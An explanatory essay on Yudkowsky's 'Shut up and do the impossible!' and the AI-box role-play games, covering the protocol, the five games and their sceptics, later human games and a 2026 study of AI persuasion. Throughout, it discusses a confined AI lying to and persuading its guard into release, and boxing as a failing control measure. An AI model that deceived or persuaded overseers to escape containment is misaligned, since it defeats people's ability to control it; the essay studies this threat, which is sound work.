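# Yudkowsky's "Shut up and do the impossible!" and the AI-box experiment

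## The box games: rules, players and results

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on AI who has argued since the early 2000s that machines more capable than people could escape human control, with disastrous results. He has spent most of his career at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which in 2002 was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. When MIRI published Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, it described Yudkowsky, its own employee, as the foremost researcher on Friendly AI, his early name for a very powerful AI that reliably acts for human good. In October 2008 he published *Shut up and do the impossible!*, an essay on how to attack problems that look impossible, on the group blog Overcoming Bias. The post later moved to LessWrong, a forum that opened in 2009. Its main example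 is the AI-box experiment, a text-chat role-play in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another to release it. Yudkowsky had played the AI five times, winning three games and losing two. The essay returns to the game at nearly every step, so its argument is hard to follow without knowing the rules, players and results.

### The dispute over sealed hardware

The game grew out of a recurring argument about boxing, the proposal to keep a dangerous AI safe by isolating it from the world. Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to the futurist mailing list SL4, presented the argument as a dialogue between two unnamed people. One wants to build AI inside sealed hardware, with a single communications channel to its programmers, and keep it there until they are convinced that it is safe. The other replies that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human.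 A transhuman AI, Yudkowsky's term in 2002 for one that thinks faster and better than any human, would talk its way out, because the people at the other end of the channel are part of the security system and are not secure. The first speaker is unconvinced, arguing that it would always be possible to say no, whatever the AI came up with.

More argument was unlikely to settle this. Nobody had a transhuman AI to test, and someone who says they can't imagine a persuasive message is describing their own imagination, which others can't easily dispute. So Yudkowsky played the AI himself. If an ordinary human could persuade someone who had resolved in advance to refuse, then resolve would look like a poor safeguard against anything smarter. A failure by Yudkowsky, though, would not show that a smarter mind would also fail.

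Some members of the list doubted that the exercise could prove anything. Michael Wiik called it ridiculous and pointed out that the person playing the AI might lie, even when promising to follow the rules. Yudkowsky replied on 7 July 2002, in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, that he wanted to refute people who planned to build an AI and keep it confined until it convinced them that it was Friendly, and who could not imagine it changing their minds against their will.

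### The protocol

Yudkowsky wrote the rules down only after the second game. For the first two games, both played in 2002, the players had agreed only to secrecy and a minimum length of two hours. Yudkowsky says on his protocol page that he voluntarily followed the AI player's rules in both games, and that he wished he had thought of the guard's rules in time. The protocol is therefore only a partial guide to how those games went.

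One player, called the AI party, plays the confined AI. The other, called the Gatekeeper, plays the guard, who alone decides whether to release it. They meet in a private chat channel, and if the Gatekeeper does not release the AI, the AI party pays a sum that Yudkowsky called the handicap.

Within the fiction, the AI can promise anything, but the person playing it may not offer the Gatekeeper real money, arrange for someone else to offer it, or hire thugs to make threats. A release counts only if it is voluntary. A Gatekeeper who types "You are out" in reply to an unrelated question has not lost, nor has one who accepts the blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device or grants the AI a limited internet connection, although a real AI could use either to escape. The game therefore covers only escapes that a guard deliberately allows, and leaves out those through carelessness or deceit, which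 a real jailer would also have to fear. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which a Trojan horse would count and a third party would judge, but he left it for others to try.

The Gatekeeper's main duty is to take part. They may not turn away from the screen and listen to classical music for two hours. Until the minimum time is up, they also may not set up a situation in which they destroy the AI's hardware as soon as it argues for its freedom. Nor can they avoid engaging by making demands that nobody could act out in a chat. If they insist on a cure for cancer, the AI party can say it has provided one, and both players then treat the cure as real. If they ask for a week to think, the AI party can declare that the week has passed. The Gatekeeper may not consult friends or refer the matter to an imaginary committee.

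The Gatekeeper can resist in any way they like, short of ending the conversation early. They can argue logically or illogically, flatly refuse, or drop out of character. The AI party controls the facts of the story, including the results of tests on the AI, what its source code looks like, and who built it and how. If the AI provides a cure for cancer, the Gatekeeper cannot declare that it killed the patients, but they are free not to care whether it worked. Under the rule Yudkowsky called primary, the AI party is exempt from the usual ethical limits on persuasion. The AI party may lie, and the Gatekeeper should treat any assurance of honesty, even one made by telephone outside the game, as a possible tactic.

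The Gatekeeper settles disputes about the rules. Yudkowsky also gave this as his reply to the worry about cheating. An AI party wins only when the Gatekeeper tells the public "I let the AI out", so breaking a rule would not help the AI party unless the Gatekeeper agreed to it, and Yudkowsky thought getting that consent would "show something in itself". He recommended that the players announce the game and the handicap on a public forum beforehand, and that a Gatekeeper with a digital signature use it to sign the message announcing a release.

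Everything except the outcome stays secret unless both players agree to disclose it. When a list member asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky replied on 9 July 2002 that secrecy was part of the point, because people who read a transcript would say they would not have fallen for that, while people who did not know what had happened to the Gatekeeper would find it harder to convince themselves that they were immune. He has kept to that reason since. He also joked that he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password" (a root password gives full control of a computer system). A more ordinary reason, given on the protocol page, is that neither player has to worry about embarrassment. The rule also prevents anyone outside the game from checking how a result came about, and Yudkowsky classed the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

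As a partial remedy, Hal Finney, a cryptographer on the list, proposed that third parties question each Gatekeeper in public before the game. He wondered how committed the Gatekeepers had been, and the questioning would let readers judge how firm each one was at the outset. Yudkowsky liked the idea and promised to suggest it next time. The protocol page includes it as a reader's recommendation, but Yudkowsky's later account of the remaining games does not mention any such interview.

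### The five games

| Game | Date | Gatekeeper | Stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 2002 | Nathan Russell | Yudkowsky pays $10 if he stays in the box | Release |
| 2 | July 2002 | David McFadzean | Yudkowsky pays $20 if he stays in the box | Release |
| 3 | Unconfirmed | Carl Shulman, from forum recollection | Gatekeeper pays if persuaded; sum unconfirmed | Release |
| 4 | Unconfirmed | Russell Wallace; place in the order from forum recollection | Gatekeeper pays if persuaded; sum unconfirmed | No release |
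| 5 | Unconfirmed | "D. Alex", from forum recollection | Gatekeeper pays if persuaded; sum unconfirmed | No release |

Nathan Russell was the first Gatekeeper. In Yudkowsky's 2008 retelling, Russell had found it hard to imagine any words that would make him break a firm resolution he had already made. Yudkowsky told him to resolve whatever he liked, as strongly and as far in advance as he liked, and offered him $10 by PayPal if he held out for the whole session, but Russell let him out.

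David McFadzean knew of that result when he took his turn in July. Yudkowsky describes McFadzean, his second opponent, as better known in the community and unwilling to accept that one person's surrender proved anything about himself. Yudkowsky asked him whether even a transhuman AI would fail to persuade him. After some serious thought, McFadzean said he could not imagine anything it might say that would, and they agreed on $20. Yudkowsky calls this a bet in the 2008 post, but in 2002 he recorded it as a handicap that only he might have to pay.

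This second game lasted around four hours, according to Yudkowsky, who was correcting Finney's assumption that two hours had been enough. McFadzean had agreed to listen for at least two hours and could then have left, but he stayed and later released the AI. Later descriptions often mistake this minimum for a deadline. RationalWiki's article *AI-box experiment*, in a copy from 2021, describes the game as ending when the two hours run out, and concludes that a Gatekeeper need only sit through them, which is a fair account of a Gatekeeper's options.

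The evidence for these two results is fairly good. RationalWiki cites a message that Russell sent to SL4 on 8 March 2002 for his game, and a message from McFadzean dated 5 July for the other. Both Gatekeepers reported on their games under their own names, within the community that had followed the dispute.

The other three games are much less well documented. Yudkowsky never added them to the protocol page, which still lists only the two earlier wins, and at least one reader of the 2008 post commented that the losses were news to them. In that post, Yudkowsky says people had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out, and he quotes one offer of $5,000. In 2002 he paid if he failed, so a Gatekeeper who gave in only missed out on $10 or $20. Under the later offers, a Gatekeeper who gave in would pay Yudkowsky, possibly thousands of dollars. He admits that the money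 tempted him, and says he first made sure his opponents could afford to lose it. He won the first of these games and lost the next two.

The opponents had changed as well. In 2002 Yudkowsky's policy, stated on his page, was to play only with people who advocated boxing to contain transhuman AI and could not imagine how such an AI might persuade them. The later challengers would not have qualified, since they were curious but did not strike him as sincerely convinced that an AI could not persuade them. Because the stakes and the kind of opponent changed together, the two losses cannot confidently be attributed to either change.

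Yudkowsky did not name the three. The best documented is Russell Wallace, who described his game in the comments under the post. He did not let the AI out, and wrote that he treated release as a serious question throughout but "at no point was I on the verge of doing it". He added that both players followed the spirit as well as the letter of the protocol, and that he was too absorbed to think about the money. RationalWiki also lists him as one of the two Gatekeepers who won.

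The other two names come only from recollections in a later forum discussion. Participants gave the order as Carl Shulman, who released the AI, then Wallace and a player known as D. Alex, who both refused. Shulman later worked at Yudkowsky's institute. One contributor compared how much the money had mattered to Wallace and D. Alex with how much it had mattered to "me", which suggests that the contributor was Shulman. This makes the list more credible but doesn't confirm it. The same contributor thought the later stakes were more than a hundred times the earlier ones, which is consistent with offers in the thousands, but the sum in each game is unknown.

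The dates cannot be confirmed either. An undated web page, *AI-Box Experiment*, places the games in 2004 and 2005, but its only source for the end year is Yudkowsky's post, which gives no dates. The range that can be firmly established is wider. Yudkowsky's announcement of 6 July 2002 counts two games so far, and he had finished all five by October 2008. A reader commenting on the post asked for a record of the later games that included the players, their statements and the stakes, but got no reply there.

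### Why Yudkowsky stopped

In the post, Yudkowsky says he ended the series after the fifth game because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose. Losing after a desperate effort "wrecked" him for that day and the next. He calls himself a sore loser, and he draws on these defeats to warn that an attempt at the impossible can fail and will hurt when it does.

Yudkowsky gave two more reasons in the comments, after a reader argued that he could not have a general power over other people's minds, since he would have used it to raise money for his institute. He was aghast at the assumption that he had no ethics. Part of his motive for the original game had been to test an ability he thought he had but could never use in real life. He wanted to know whether he was really giving something up for his ethics or only overrating himself. But going all-out against another person also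 meant practising abilities he did not think he should practise. He had enjoyed thinking in a way that was new to him, but did not take the enjoyment as a sign that it was wise.

Yudkowsky's last doubt was about consent. The protocol lifts the usual ethical limits on persuasion, and he had been pleased with how cleverly it let him use everything he had against a willing opponent. Looking back, he thought that his opponents had probably not understood what they were agreeing to, and that there "wasn't really informed consent".

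## Yudkowsky's argument: intending to solve a problem that looks impossible

Yudkowsky published *Shut up and do the impossible!* on 8 October 2008, after writing several posts on effort and difficulty over about a week. He expected readers to remember those posts, so the essay only briefly covers some steps of the argument that the earlier posts explain more fully.

### What people mean by "impossible"

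When he was younger, Yudkowsky complained that it was impossible to develop a theory of intelligence as precise as the theories of physics, to prove an AI correct, or to understand morality or subjective experience. He wishes he could send his younger self the message in the essay's title. He thinks the message is reasonable because people who call something impossible seldom have a mathematical proof in a field they understand well. They usually mean that they see no way to do it, or that it looks too hard for any human. A year or five years of study can change that impression.

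In his account, a problem looks impossible when someone searches for a line of attack, finds none, and mistakes that failure for a fact about the problem. *On Doing the Impossible* (Yudkowsky, 2008), published two days earlier, explains why the failure is weak evidence. A person who is confused about a subject will find no solutions in it, but cannot tell how much work will remain once the confusion clears. Yudkowsky added that study helps people if they avoid blind alleys and have enough native ability. One reader of the October essay wanted to reserve the word "impossible" for things like trisecting an angle with straightedge and compass, or getting free energy from an arrangement of magnets. People know why these problems have no solution, and nothing Yudkowsky wrote suggests attempting them.

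Yudkowsky chose the box game as his example because it was easy, calling it the least impossible impossibility he ever accomplished. He asks readers who find it merely interesting to imagine themselves as the forum posters who could not believe the results. But he admits that the game never seemed impossible to him. His wins therefore illustrate how wrong other people's sense of impossibility can be, but they are weaker evidence that his method works for someone to whom the task does seem impossible.

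### The ladder of effort

The essay ranks four increasingly demanding attitudes to a hard problem. Yudkowsky applies them to someone playing the AI who has already decided not to give up, perhaps because someone will shoot their daughter if they fail, or only out of pride. The Gatekeeper can keep typing "No" until the session ends.

The lowest attitude is *tsuyoku naritai*, Japanese for "I want to become stronger". It means resolving to do better than last time instead of humbly confessing one's failures. A player with this attitude can lose, think, and play a better second game. Winning might still take many games, and some problems do not allow a second attempt. Yudkowsky gives the attitude some credit, because a player who asks how, specifically, to do better through skill is no longer in awe of the problem and has begun to work on it.

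*Isshokenmei*, a desperate effort, means working as if one's life were at stake. A player making this kind of effort tries harder with methods they already know, which will not help if none of those methods can get them out of the box.

Yudkowsky ranks the "extraordinary effort", the subject of his post the day before, above this. It means leaving one's training and comfort zone, doing what others are not doing, and accepting the risk of working outside the usual system. This at least requires thought. But he imagines a player who does leave their comfort zone and still fails to get out of the box. The player brainstorms for five minutes, comes up with all sorts of wacky ideas, and reports that none is good enough because the other person can just keep refusing.

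A player with any of the first three attitudes can achieve their goal and still lose the game, whereas a player with the fourth, "shut up and do the impossible," aims only to get out of the box.

### Trying and intending to win

Yudkowsky had prepared this step a week earlier in *Trying to Try* (2008). The post opens with Yoda's line from *Star Wars*, "Do, or do not. There is no try." Yudkowsky had once thought this stupid, because success is not a basic action that a person can simply choose to perform, and no plan works with probability 1. He came to think Yoda was wiser than that, because a person can confuse winning with trying to win, much as they can confuse snow with the word "snow". Winning depends on what happens in the world, but trying depends only on what the person does, so anyone who aims at trying can stop once they have done enough to say that they tried. The post ends with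 sarcastic advice to congratulate yourself on putting in 100%, followed by the instruction "Win, or fail. There is no best."

In the October essay, an imagined objector raises Yudkowsky's old complaint that succeeding is not a basic action, that some contests are unfair, and that the Gatekeeper can always say no. Yudkowsky answers "True" and repeats the demand to shut up and do the impossible.

One sensible reading of this apparent refusal to argue is that intending to win raises a player's standard for an acceptable answer. A player cannot choose the outcome but can choose when to stop searching. Someone who only means to try will stop with a respectable list of ideas, while someone who means to win will reject every idea that would not work and keep looking, even if that leaves the list empty.

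The essay does not tell the player where to look for a solution. In a 2025 LessWrong discussion, *What are the skills for communicating "impossible problems can be defeated"*, one writer admired the essay as evocative prose but complained that Yudkowsky was aiming for "Deep Mystery" and described no specific cognitive procedure. The complaint is fair, and the secrecy of the games made the missing procedure hard to work out. Yudkowsky's only hint about his wins was that he had used no super-clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

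In his earlier post, *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky writes that not running away takes seconds, working takes hours, and sticking at a problem takes years. He had once thought that perseverance meant 14-hour days, which he could not manage. He admits that when the work gets too hard, he stops and reads or watches something. He came to value staying with a very difficult problem for years, even when other work would have brought larger personal rewards.

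### Holding two views at once

Yudkowsky argues that the player should not raise their estimate of success even slightly above what the evidence supports. They should keep in mind every reason to expect failure, above all that the Gatekeeper can simply refuse, because a player who forgets the obstacle will settle for a plan that fails to address it. He adds that someone who can state exactly why a thing is impossible is often close to a solution. He doesn't defend this rule of thumb, but an exact statement of the obstacle at least specifies what a solution has to overcome.

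The player must also really intend to solve the problem. Those who believe in their hearts that they will fail will do a little brainstorming, reject the results and say "Oh well". A player can therefore see the "full impossibility" of the problem and still intend to solve it only if they don't conclude that failure is certain. Yudkowsky accepts this and wants the player to expect neither a sure loss nor a sure win. He compares the position to a story in which Bambi takes on Godzilla and the readers seriously don't know who will win.

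He calls the result an "awful tension" and thinks people will do a lot to escape it. Some seize on a weak solution, like the readers who were sure he had won by threatening to destroy the world once he got out, or by offering the Gatekeeper a trillion dollars. A Gatekeeper would probably answer either with another "No", and Yudkowsky thinks these readers were working too hard to convince themselves that the problem was not impossible. Others escape into faith that they will win. A confident player may make only a modest effort, or a desperate one in the belief that a fair universe will reward it, and then lose. He also warns against taking comfort in an uncertain chance, because a player who aims only for a chance is sure to get one and is back to merely trying.

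Yudkowsky gives little psychological advice. Tom McCabe wrote in the comments that the tension made his brain seize up and panic, and asked how to calm down enough to think. Yudkowsky recommended Douglas Adams's "Don't panic", and remarked that a person who couldn't do even that would have little luck with the extraordinary parts. Years later, a reader called buybuydandavis made a more usable suggestion in a comment on Yudkowsky's post of 6 October. The reader argued that trying draws attention to one's own success or failure, and that people often find it easy to see the answer to someone else's problem. The reader's technique was to imagine an older brother, Jonathan, and let him think about the problem.

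### The application to Friendly AI

The problem Yudkowsky cared about was Friendly AI. Near the end of the essay he says "clearly and forthrightly" that building a Friendly AI is impossible, and that by now his readers should see why they need not panic. He is using "impossible" in the sense he has just explained, since a paragraph earlier he writes that the problem is "not truly impossible", though it might be beyond human ability, or beyond his own.

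Some people working on AI told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI could not be done, and he was fairly sure that they had not made even a token attempt. He expected that if they agreed to try for five minutes by the clock, they would find nothing, because they would only want to be able to say that they had tried.

The other group proposed solutions, such as keeping an AI in a box, building a community of AIs that would be safe as a whole although no member was trustworthy, or just making an AI that does some particular thing. Yudkowsky says that explaining the flaws in each would take a long time, and instead offers the general rule of being very suspicious of any proposal that seems to need only an ordinary effort. So he saw the sealed computer that had started the box games as another weak solution that people turned to in order to escape the tension.

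The rule is useful for deciding which proposals to consider first, but it cannot show that any of them is wrong. It relies on Yudkowsky's judgement of how hard the problem is, and someone with a simple proposal disputes that judgement. Rejecting a proposal on this basis also doesn't tell the proposer what is wrong with it.

People also asked Yudkowsky how likely it was that humanity would survive, that anyone could build a Friendly AI, and that he could build one himself. He declined to give odds and insisted that he was not being evasive. He had solved some seemingly impossible problems before. This one was harder than any of them, but he planned to work on it for longer, and he did not know how to combine those facts into a number. He thought zero was clearly wrong, but beyond that he had only a feeling that the chance depended heavily on his own choices and on things nobody yet knew, which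 made for "a wildly unstable probability estimate".

He did not recommend working this way in general. Each step up the ladder demands more of a person, and he saw nothing heroic in making more effort than a problem needs. He reserved the last step for "very special occasions", with his own two defeats as a warning. In his post of 6 October, he had compared the stakes to a poker game in which talent is only the ante and the chips are the years of your life.

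### Objections from the comments

Several readers thought the word "impossible" was too strong. Under Yudkowsky's earlier post, asdf4321 asked him to put it in quotation marks for the sake of posterity. Another reader saw no difference between "impossible" in this sense and "very hard", except that "shut up and do the very hard" does not sound as good. In the comments on *Shut up and do the impossible!*, someone answered that "impossible" in quotation marks is not intimidating, and that the difficulty lies in facing a problem that simply looks impossible. Luke A. Somers added that the advice was for problems that might actually be impossible, where nobody can prove whether they are.

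These replies succeed because the two kinds of problem call for different work. A person with a very hard task can often see the steps and estimate how long they will take, and a desperate effort may be what the task needs. When a problem looks impossible, the person can't see the steps and so has no basis for an estimate. Readers disagreed about whether Friendly AI was entirely the second kind of problem. A commenter called pdf23ds took Yudkowsky to believe that it would normally occupy a whole civilisation for decades, and thought people knew enough to estimate the minimum they had left to learn. Another replied that they couldn't estimate even that, since each confusion keeps people from seeing what comes after it.

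One reader raised a stronger objection to the refusal to give a probability, arguing that such uncertain cases are where the "outside view" works best, meaning a forecast based on the record of similar cases and not on the details of the case at hand. Yudkowsky had already had this argument with Robin Hanson, the economist with whom he shared the blog Overcoming Bias. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to a futurist mailing list, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive. He wrote that the method needs cases that are nearly independent draws from the same pool, and that people tend to choose their analogies after deciding on the answer. Hanson replied that the article they were discussing set no such requirement. In *Parsing The Parable*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggested that Yudkowsky must think he could reason about future AI as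 reliably as aerospace engineers reason about aircraft, and not as badly as project planners predict their own schedules.

Yudkowsky's best reply came later, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, where he called the difficulty of choosing a comparison group "reference class tennis". A blogger known as taw had grouped belief in a coming intelligence explosion with all beliefs in the coming of a new world, and put their success rate at 0%. Hanson grouped the same event with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, four occasions when growth suddenly sped up, and so made a rather different prediction. If the answer depends on the choice of group, a figure taken from one group deserves little trust. But that is a reason to give a wide range, and Yudkowsky gave none. It also doesn't help his case much that the outcome depended on his own choices, since the same is true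 of ordinary projects, and their past records still predict delays. The reader had the stronger argument on this point, because anyone deciding whether to spend years on Friendly AI, or to pay others to do so, needs at least rough odds.

Another commenter cited the Wright brothers, who achieved heavier-than-air flight after people had called it impossible, and described their solution as a clever shortcut and an easy way out. The history suggests that it was not easy. The brothers found that the published tables of aerodynamic data were wrong, built a wind tunnel to make their own measurements, and learned to control an aircraft by building and testing. Yudkowsky also allows for shortcuts, saying he would take one if it existed but had yet to find any. Still, the example is a reason not to judge a proposal by how much effort it appears to need. A commenter named bfinn offered public-key encryption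 as another feat that once looked impossible. With it, someone can see a coded message and know how the sender encoded it, yet still be unable to read it. An idea that is simple to use may have been very hard to find, and its simplicity is no sign that it will fail.

The remaining objection was to the choice of problem. One reader told a story of three men on a sinking boat. The first wants to patch the hull, the second wants to plot a course for land before the water runs out, and the third wants to design a better ship that can also withstand giant squid. The reader thought all three were useful in proportion to their chances, but that too few people were doing the second man's job, and advised Yudkowsky to skip the impossible if he had any other reasonable option. Phil Goetz made a historical argument for the same advice under the post of 6 October. He wrote that philosophers started on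 "impossible" problems thousands of years ago, and that science began when some of them gave up and turned to problems they had a chance of solving. In his account, this approach eventually solved most of the impossible problems too. In the same thread, a reader called frelkins gave the example of Christiaan Huygens, who noticed while ill in bed that the pendulums of his clocks always ended up swinging in opposite directions. The principle behind this small observation turned out to apply to lasers and fireflies.

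Goetz's advice is sound in general, and Yudkowsky mostly concedes this by reserving his own for special occasions. For Friendly AI, his answer has to be that the problem cannot wait. Reaching the great questions through easier ones, as Goetz suggests, took centuries, and wrong answers along the way seldom did lasting harm. But if people are likely to build an AI more capable than themselves before they know how to make it safe, and if the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again, then working on easier problems helps only if it produces an answer in time. A reader who doubts either condition has good reason to follow Goetz.

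## What the box games show: believers, sceptics and later evidence

Yudkowsky's games are evidence about boxing only if a human's success at persuasion indicates what a superintelligence could do. The cryptographer Hal Finney drew that inference within days of the second game. He wrote to the SL4 mailing list that he would never have believed that people who seemed firmly committed could change their minds after two hours of conversation, and that a superintelligence should be far better at changing minds than Yudkowsky.

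Part of this argument needs very little evidence. McFadzean could not imagine even a transhuman AI persuading him, and then he released a human pretending to be one. If he was sincere both times, people can be wrong when they feel sure they could always say no, and other people's refusals do not change that. RationalWiki's contributors are generally hostile to Yudkowsky, but their article *AI-box experiment* accepts that a real AI would have much more than two hours and would need to succeed only once. It also concedes that consistent wins under rules so unfavourable to the AI party would strongly support Yudkowsky.

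The rest of the argument assumes that skill at persuasion keeps growing with intelligence, which the games did not test. RationalWiki's contributors doubt it. They point out that people cling to dogmas despite evidence, argument and social pressure, and suggest that a wider gap in intellect can make persuasion harder, giving the example of trying to convince a two-year-old that they don't want a cookie. A toddler who cannot follow an argument is a poor model for an adult whose job is to listen to one. Still, a listener's stubbornness may limit what any speaker can achieve, however clever, and games between two humans cannot show where that limit lies.

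### Secrecy and the Gatekeepers' testimony

Some sceptics doubted that the wins were real. In the comments on *Shut up and do the impossible*, one reader thought Yudkowsky was more likely to have secretly paid his opponents than to have persuaded them, since the only evidence was their word. Ron Garret asked how anyone could know that Russell Wallace, the Gatekeeper answering questions there, was not a persona of Yudkowsky's. Wallace replied that he had not let the AI out. Another commenter described how much work it would have taken to invent Nathan Russell and McFadzean with believable histories, and found traces of Nathan Russell elsewhere after a five-minute search.

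The same suspicion came up in *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread that Byzantine Laser started on the forum of Eclipse Phase, a science-fiction role-playing game. A contributor called gambler1650, writing as a scientist, asked why anyone should believe the games had taken place. Arenamontanus answered that some of the people involved were personal acquaintances and very sincere, and added that readers would now have to judge Arenamontanus's credibility too. A hoax remains possible, but a hoaxer would have had little reason to announce two defeats.

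Secrecy does more damage by hiding how determined each Gatekeeper was and why three of them gave in. Yudkowsky was probably right that many readers of a transcript would think they could have held out. But one commenter argued that if a way of getting out stops working once people know about it, every AI researcher should hear of it. Someone replied that researchers might then overestimate how well protected they were against methods they had not heard of. That risk is a better reason to publish with a warning than to publish nothing.

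In the 2008 comments, Wallace was the only Gatekeeper to describe how a game was played. He said that there were "no cheap tricks involved" and that he would not have signed up if the money had mattered more to him than finding out what would happen. His testimony makes it more credible that Yudkowsky played fairly, but Yudkowsky lost that game, so it cannot explain his wins. A commenter, Silas, objected that nobody knew what Wallace would count as a cheap trick. Readers have only Yudkowsky's own assurance that he won without bribing the other player or otherwise breaking the spirit of the experiment. After his game, Wallace still believed that no possible entity could get him to do arbitrary things through text chat if it had only ordinary sources of information about him.

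Yudkowsky, who had himself called the results anecdotal, left it to readers to decide whether that is better than no evidence.

### Who the Gatekeepers were

RationalWiki's contributors claim that Yudkowsky beat his own "acolytes" and lost to outsiders, so his record measures how convincing his ideas are to people who already hold them. The known facts only partly support this. Russell and McFadzean belonged to a community in which Yudkowsky was a leading voice, but both doubted that an AI could talk its way out, which was the point in dispute. If Carl Shulman was the third Gatekeeper, the claim fits him better, since he later worked at Yudkowsky's institute. Wallace was not a complete outsider, since he was reading and commenting on Yudkowsky's blog in 2008, and little is known about "D. Alex" beyond the name. Elsewhere in the same article, RationalWiki's contributors describe all the Gatekeepers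 as random people who challenged Yudkowsky, which is hard to reconcile with their claim about acolytes.

A weaker version of the charge is more plausible. A Gatekeeper who disagrees with Yudkowsky about boxing can still share his fear of powerful AI, and might welcome a result that made others take the danger seriously. Several readers of the 2008 post suspected that this had influenced the wins. Finney had a related doubt about the Gatekeepers' commitment. He wondered why they wanted to keep the AI in the box at all, and what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds.

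In the later forum discussion, the contributor who seems to be Shulman said he had gone into his game intending to be indifferent to the money, because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He thought that Yudkowsky could not win against anyone with a real motive outside the game, whether money or status, and that this win had made Yudkowsky overconfident before the two losses. By that account, the third release is weak evidence about how a guard determined to refuse would act.

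Sceptics also argue that a real guard would have far more to fear than losing $10. Others replied that a bet distorts the game in the opposite direction, because it gives the Gatekeeper a reason to refuse even when convinced that release would be right within the story. A real guard might have strong reasons to release an AI that seemed safe and could do a great deal of good. Both points are sound, so it is hard to say whether the games with small bets or those with large ones were closer to the real situation.

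Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's observation that many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but very few get out that way because they have to convince an institution rather than one person. The game gives one Gatekeeper sole power to release the AI, so its results do not carry over directly to a project that divides that power.

### Counting losses as well as wins

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much the choice of Gatekeepers matters. Suppose a reader is weighing two opinions about how often a skilled human playing the AI can persuade determined people. If the answer is "often", his chance of winning any one game is 0.6, and if it is "rarely", the chance is 0.1. Assume that the result of one game does not affect the next.

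Three wins have a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 under "often" and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 under "rarely". The wins alone therefore favour "often" by 216 to 1. Each of the two losses has a probability of 0.4 under "often" and 0.9 under "rarely". Including them cuts the ratio to about 43 to 1, so ignoring the losses overstates the evidence fivefold.

If resolved people do rarely give in, but these five Gatekeepers were more sympathetic than most, the chance of a win against each of them might be 0.4 even though "rarely" is true. The ratio would then fall to 1.5 to 1. A reader who began by thinking "rarely" ten times as likely as "often" would end up favouring "often" by about 4 to 1 with a ratio of 43, but "rarely" by almost 7 to 1 with a ratio of 1.5. If RationalWiki's charge were entirely correct, with a chance of winning of 0.4 against the three Gatekeepers who gave in and 0.1 against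 the two who refused, the same five results would slightly favour "rarely".

Anyone who wants to know how often persuasion works therefore has to count losses as well as wins. Losses matter less to the modest claim that persuasion sometimes works, since a single genuine release would establish it. But whether a release was genuine depends partly on how resolved the Gatekeeper was, so believers and sceptics who disagree about the games mostly disagree about how resolved the Gatekeepers were.

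### Later games between people

Other people have played since, usually under some version of Yudkowsky's rules. Justin Corwin, another contributor to SL4, reported winning as the AI. In the Eclipse Phase thread, Arenamontanus took a second player's success as further evidence that even a persuasive AI of human ability would be hard to keep locked up. One commenter on the 2008 post said he had signed up to play the AI, and later reported that he had lost. Someone who was apparently his Gatekeeper said he had put up a very good fight.

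A LessWrong member called Tuxedage lost as the AI in January 2013. Later that year, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported two victories, escaping once as the AI and once, as the Gatekeeper, keeping a player called Fjoelsvider in the box. Tuxedage then lost two more games as the AI in September. One of them, against a Gatekeeper called Alexei, lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. The stakes were $300 to play and $750 if Tuxedage won, with the winnings going to MIRI, so a Gatekeeper who liked MIRI's work might not have minded losing the money much. They also discussed the rules at length beforehand, because Alexei worried that the AI party's control over the facts of the story might allow an instant win.

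The 2024 account *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game in which the Gatekeeper let the AI out. The Gatekeeper lived with the AI player, and the two had not registered the game in advance. The Gatekeeper was also certain from the outset that a real superintelligence could break out, and did not think that resisting a human would show much about resisting a superintelligence. Under his 2002 policy, Yudkowsky would not have played against such a Gatekeeper.

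Leaving Corwin aside, and adding a Gatekeeper's victory reported in a 2022 LessWrong post, these accounts come to two releases and six refusals. They can't establish a release rate, because people choose whether to report their games and nobody knows how many went unreported. Releases make better stories than refusals, so they may be reported more often, although Tuxedage did publish the defeats. The later games make it more credible that Gatekeepers occasionally release the AI, since the evidence no longer depends on Yudkowsky's word or his particular talents. They also suggest that a Gatekeeper who wants to refuse usually can.

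### The 2026 persuasion experiments

By 2026 researchers no longer needed a human to play the AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, whose plans they publicly recorded before collecting data. The main results cover 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

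In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, and then rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was a human or an AI. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers measured each effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from randomly recruited online workers to champion debaters, who chose the issues and had paid time to research them. The best performers in most groups could win prizes of up to £1,000.

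| Human persuaders | Number | Conversations | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 132 | 1,108 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 993 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 1,081 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 975 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

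The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. This reduced the AI's lead but did not eliminate it. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to give to the charity Save the Children after talking with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group's, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

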